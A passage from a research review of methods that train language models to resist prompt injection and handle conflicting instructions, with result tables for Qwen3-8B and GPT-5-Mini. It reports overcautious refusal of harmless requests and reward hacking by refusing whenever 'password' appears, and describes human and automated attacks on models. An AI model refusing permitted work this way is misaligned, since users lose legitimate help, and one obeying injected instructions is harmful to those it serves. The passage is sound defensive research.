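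The comparison doesn't show why reasoning helped. The models trained on reasoning also wrote it at test time, so part of the gain could come from the extra computation. A version trained on mismatched reasoning, like the shuffled explanations in the earlier experiments, would have helped to separate the effect of the extra computation from the effect of the reasoning's content.

Like Das and colleagues' tagger, the method looks for instructions, so it isn't designed to catch a misleading statement of fact such as an AddSent sentence.

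### Imitating reasoning or rewarding answers

*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) compares imitation with reinforcement learning (RL). Its 7,192 training examples contain rules that a program can check, such as writing only in lowercase. In half of the examples, the user's message conflicts with the system prompt. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote 60,000 reasoning traces for the imitation training. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B in percent.

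| Training | Conflicts handled correctly | Successful injections | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt to reason about conflicts | 46.5 | 49.1 | 93.4 |
| Imitation, correct traces only | 65.3 | 51.1 | 75.8 |
| Imitation, all traces | 62.4 | 42.5 | 79.2 |
| Imitation, all traces, few trainable weights | 66.4 | 31.2 | 85.8 |
| RL with random rewards | 41.1 | 61.2 | 91.0 |
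| RL with checked answers | 63.5 | 32.6 | 94.2 |

RL with checked answers was the best compromise because it preserved the model's mathematical ability, although the best version of imitation made the model slightly more robust to both conflicts and injections. The injections came in the user's message, so the results don't show how well the model would handle instructions in retrieved documents.

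Zheng and colleagues also ran RL with reasoning switched off in both training and testing. Trained this way, Qwen3-8B handled only 45.3% of conflicts correctly. It complied with fewer harmful requests (27.6%, against 41.3% with reasoning), but also answered fewer harmless ones (77.6%, against 97.6%). Some of its apparent resistance therefore came from refusing too much.

The benefit was much smaller for a stronger model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B already handled 91.0% of conflicts with only the prompt, and RL raised this to 92.5%. For Phi-4-mini-reasoning, the success rate of injections rose from 39.5% to 57.9% after RL. Its score for responding correctly to legitimate requests also rose, from 33.3% to 71.7%, so before RL the model may have resisted many attacks only because it often failed to follow instructions of any kind.

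In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini with RL. During training, another language model wrote messages that conflicted with higher-priority instructions, tested them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them. A program checked only whether each response obeyed the higher-priority instruction. GPT-5-Mini's score rose from 0.44 to 1.00 on OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test, but only from 0.88 to 0.91 on CyberSecEval 2, a public test.

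The researchers also paid people to attack the models and let them revise their attempts. These attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before training and 11.7% after, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model. The defence was still far from complete, since an attacking model trained through RL succeeded more often as its training went on.

RL can teach a model to rely on new spurious cues. If every training task that mentions a password requires the model to keep it secret, the model can earn the reward by refusing whenever it sees the word. Guo and colleagues therefore added tasks in which the password isn't confidential and refusing counts as a failure. Without those tasks, the average score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.950 to 0.831, while robustness rose from 0.941 to 0.957. VitaminC's contrasting pairs similarly include cases where the superficial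 cue gives the wrong answer, and neither method requires human-written rationales.
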